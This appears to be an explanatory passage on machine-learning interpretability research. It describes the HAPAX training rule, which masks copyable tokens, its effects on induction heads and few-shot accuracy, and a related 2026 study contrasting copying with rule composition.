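Şahin and colleagues did nearly this with a method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but its loss leaves out every token that it could have predicted by copying. The rule masks position $j$ if the token there and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context:

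$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}.$$

Take this sentence, with each word as one token:

> The keeper wrote to Ottoline Varga, and Ottoline **Varga** wrote **to** the keeper.

The rule masks only the two words in bold, because "Ottoline Varga" and "wrote to" have both occurred before. The second "Ottoline" and the second "wrote" count towards the loss, since each follows a different word this time. The final "keeper" also counts, because "The" and "the" are different tokens. The masked words stay in the context, so the model can still use them to predict later tokens.

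This rule removes the reward for copying and also penalises it. A token that still counts towards the loss always differs from any token that followed an earlier occurrence of the previous token, because the rule would otherwise have masked it. A HAPAX model that copies at these positions is therefore penalised every time. In the terms of Aoyama and colleagues, repetition has zero reliability among the tokens that count.

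Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, one with the ordinary loss and one with HAPAX, which masked 13.2 billion of the tokens (31.7%). To control for the number of masked tokens, they trained a third model for 5,000 steps with equally many masked at random. They tested copying by giving each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checking whether it predicted the 25th. At step 5,000, accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% with random masking and 13.3% with HAPAX.

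More direct methods had failed. When the researchers penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. In a smaller model, they reset any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, and the model developed three times as many strong candidates for induction heads as usual.

### Few-shot accuracy with little copying

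The researchers tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt. They ran every task twice, the second time leaving out examples with the same answer as the query. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Kind of task (number) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
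| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Overall, the HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary model on the standard test, and better when the examples didn't contain the answer. So part of the ordinary model's score on the standard test came from repeating answers from the examples.

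The second comparison probably makes HAPAX look better than it is, however. When the examples never contain the right answer, a model trained not to repeat itself can rule out wrong answers just by avoiding the ones in the examples. In a later pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 28.8% on the standard test of labelling reviews as positive or negative, but 86.7% when every example had the opposite label to the review being tested. A model that had simply learned to judge reviews should have scored about the same on both.

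Tasks whose answers rarely appear among the examples are better evidence, because their scores barely differ between the two tests. In the standard test, the one-billion-parameter HAPAX model named the right capital for 42.3% of countries, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model. It gave the correct past tense of 78.2% of verbs, compared with 55.3%. A model could achieve only a little of these scores by ruling out answers already in the prompt, because so many other words remain possible.

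Copying should help with extractive tasks, and the HAPAX model did worse than the ordinary model on all but one of the extractive tasks that showed a significant difference. When the task was to repeat the first of three listed words, its accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. Its losses on the sentence-level tasks were similar in size. On the standard test, it scored 5.6% against 32.7% at labelling news stories by topic, and 5.2% against 20.4% on common-sense questions.

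Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them lowered its accuracy on abstractive tasks. In two further pairs of training runs, few-shot accuracy with the answer kept out of the prompt stayed below 3% until about step 3,000, then rose at the same time with and without HAPAX. By then, copying had suddenly improved in the ordinary models, but it never did so in the HAPAX models. This is strong evidence against the idea that few-shot learning can begin only after many induction heads suddenly form.

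### What the token-loss difference measures

In the ordinary model, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, as in earlier studies. But in the HAPAX model it got worse as training went on and ended below zero, even though the model was learning to do abstractive tasks from a few examples.

Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the difference using only samples in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed a repeated pair. On these samples, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and the two models did not differ significantly. The jump in the usual measure therefore comes mainly from tokens that the model can copy.

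The HAPAX model's steady improvement on non-repeated tokens shows that it still benefited from earlier text, even when its value was below zero. The model had learned to give a low probability to tokens that complete an earlier pair. These tokens are more common later in a text, so the low probabilities raise its loss more at the 500th token than at the 50th.

The ablations by Olsson and colleagues nearly eliminated the token-loss difference in small attention-only models. If that difference mostly measures copying, the ablations show that copying heads cause copying. They are still good evidence about the fall in loss over the context, but they can't support the claim that these heads produce few-shot learning.

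The sudden rise isn't evidence about few-shot learning either, at least for abstractive tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, but some of that early improvement may have come from models repeating answers in the examples, which the prompts didn't rule out.

### What HAPAX leaves open

HAPAX weakened induction heads without eliminating them. One of the HAPAX model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. By the end of training, its accuracy on random repeats was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that it regained some ability to copy after step 5,000. A small amount of copying might be enough to help the other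 heads develop.

Some prefix matching may arise without any reward for it. The researchers took the output of one layer of the ordinary model at step 5,000, which included the output of a previous-token head, and inserted it into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

The rule also leaves some useful copying in the loss, including paraphrases and single words that recur after a different word, like the second "Ottoline" in the example. The heads that copy whole words and meanings developed about as strongly under HAPAX as without it. Few-shot learning could depend on this looser copying, since in tasks such as forming plurals, much of the answer repeats the query.

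A stricter version of HAPAX also masks pairs whose tokens are only similar to those in an earlier pair, which would probably include the final "keeper" in the example. It masked 52.5% of tokens and nearly abolished the copying of random tokens. Its average on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the answer kept out, below the ordinary model in both. It still translated words better than the ordinary model and named almost the same share of capitals, 29.1%. The lower averages could mean that looser copying matters, or that the model lost too much other training signal. Masking 52.5% of tokens at random would help to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers ran a random control only for the original rule.

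The models are small by current standards, and their accuracy on many tasks is low. The main results come from one random seed. Two further seeds gave broadly similar results, although they used different hardware and numerical precision. So did the 2.8-billion-parameter models, with HAPAX scoring 25.2% on the abstractive tasks and the ordinary model 23.0%. These results don't show whether copying matters more for harder tasks or in much larger models.

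### When copying gives the wrong answer

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which copying and following the prompt's rules lead to different answers. A prompt defines word endings, for example "or" for big, "um" for one and "nak" for many. It then gives an example, in which "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and the model has to convert "big many wug". Following the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

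Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three fell in between. Size didn't determine the result, since Pythia with 12 billion parameters preferred the copied answer and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion preferred the correct one. The researchers followed the checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B most closely. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens into its training, the word "many" in the question began to influence the choice more than the misleading ending did, but accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens.

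Suppressing copying didn't speed this up. In a model with 360 million parameters, the researchers penalised ten heads that favoured the copied answer until those heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending. The model still never produced the right form. HAPAX models can learn abstractive tasks with much less copying, but this result shows that removing copying doesn't by itself teach a model to combine rules.

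Yang and colleagues also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on another billion tokens of natural passages that define a term and use it later, so that the later text depends on the earlier. This affected the test results no more than further training on ordinary text did. Models did learn to produce the missing form from synthetic documents that defined endings and then required them, but that training closely resembles the test.
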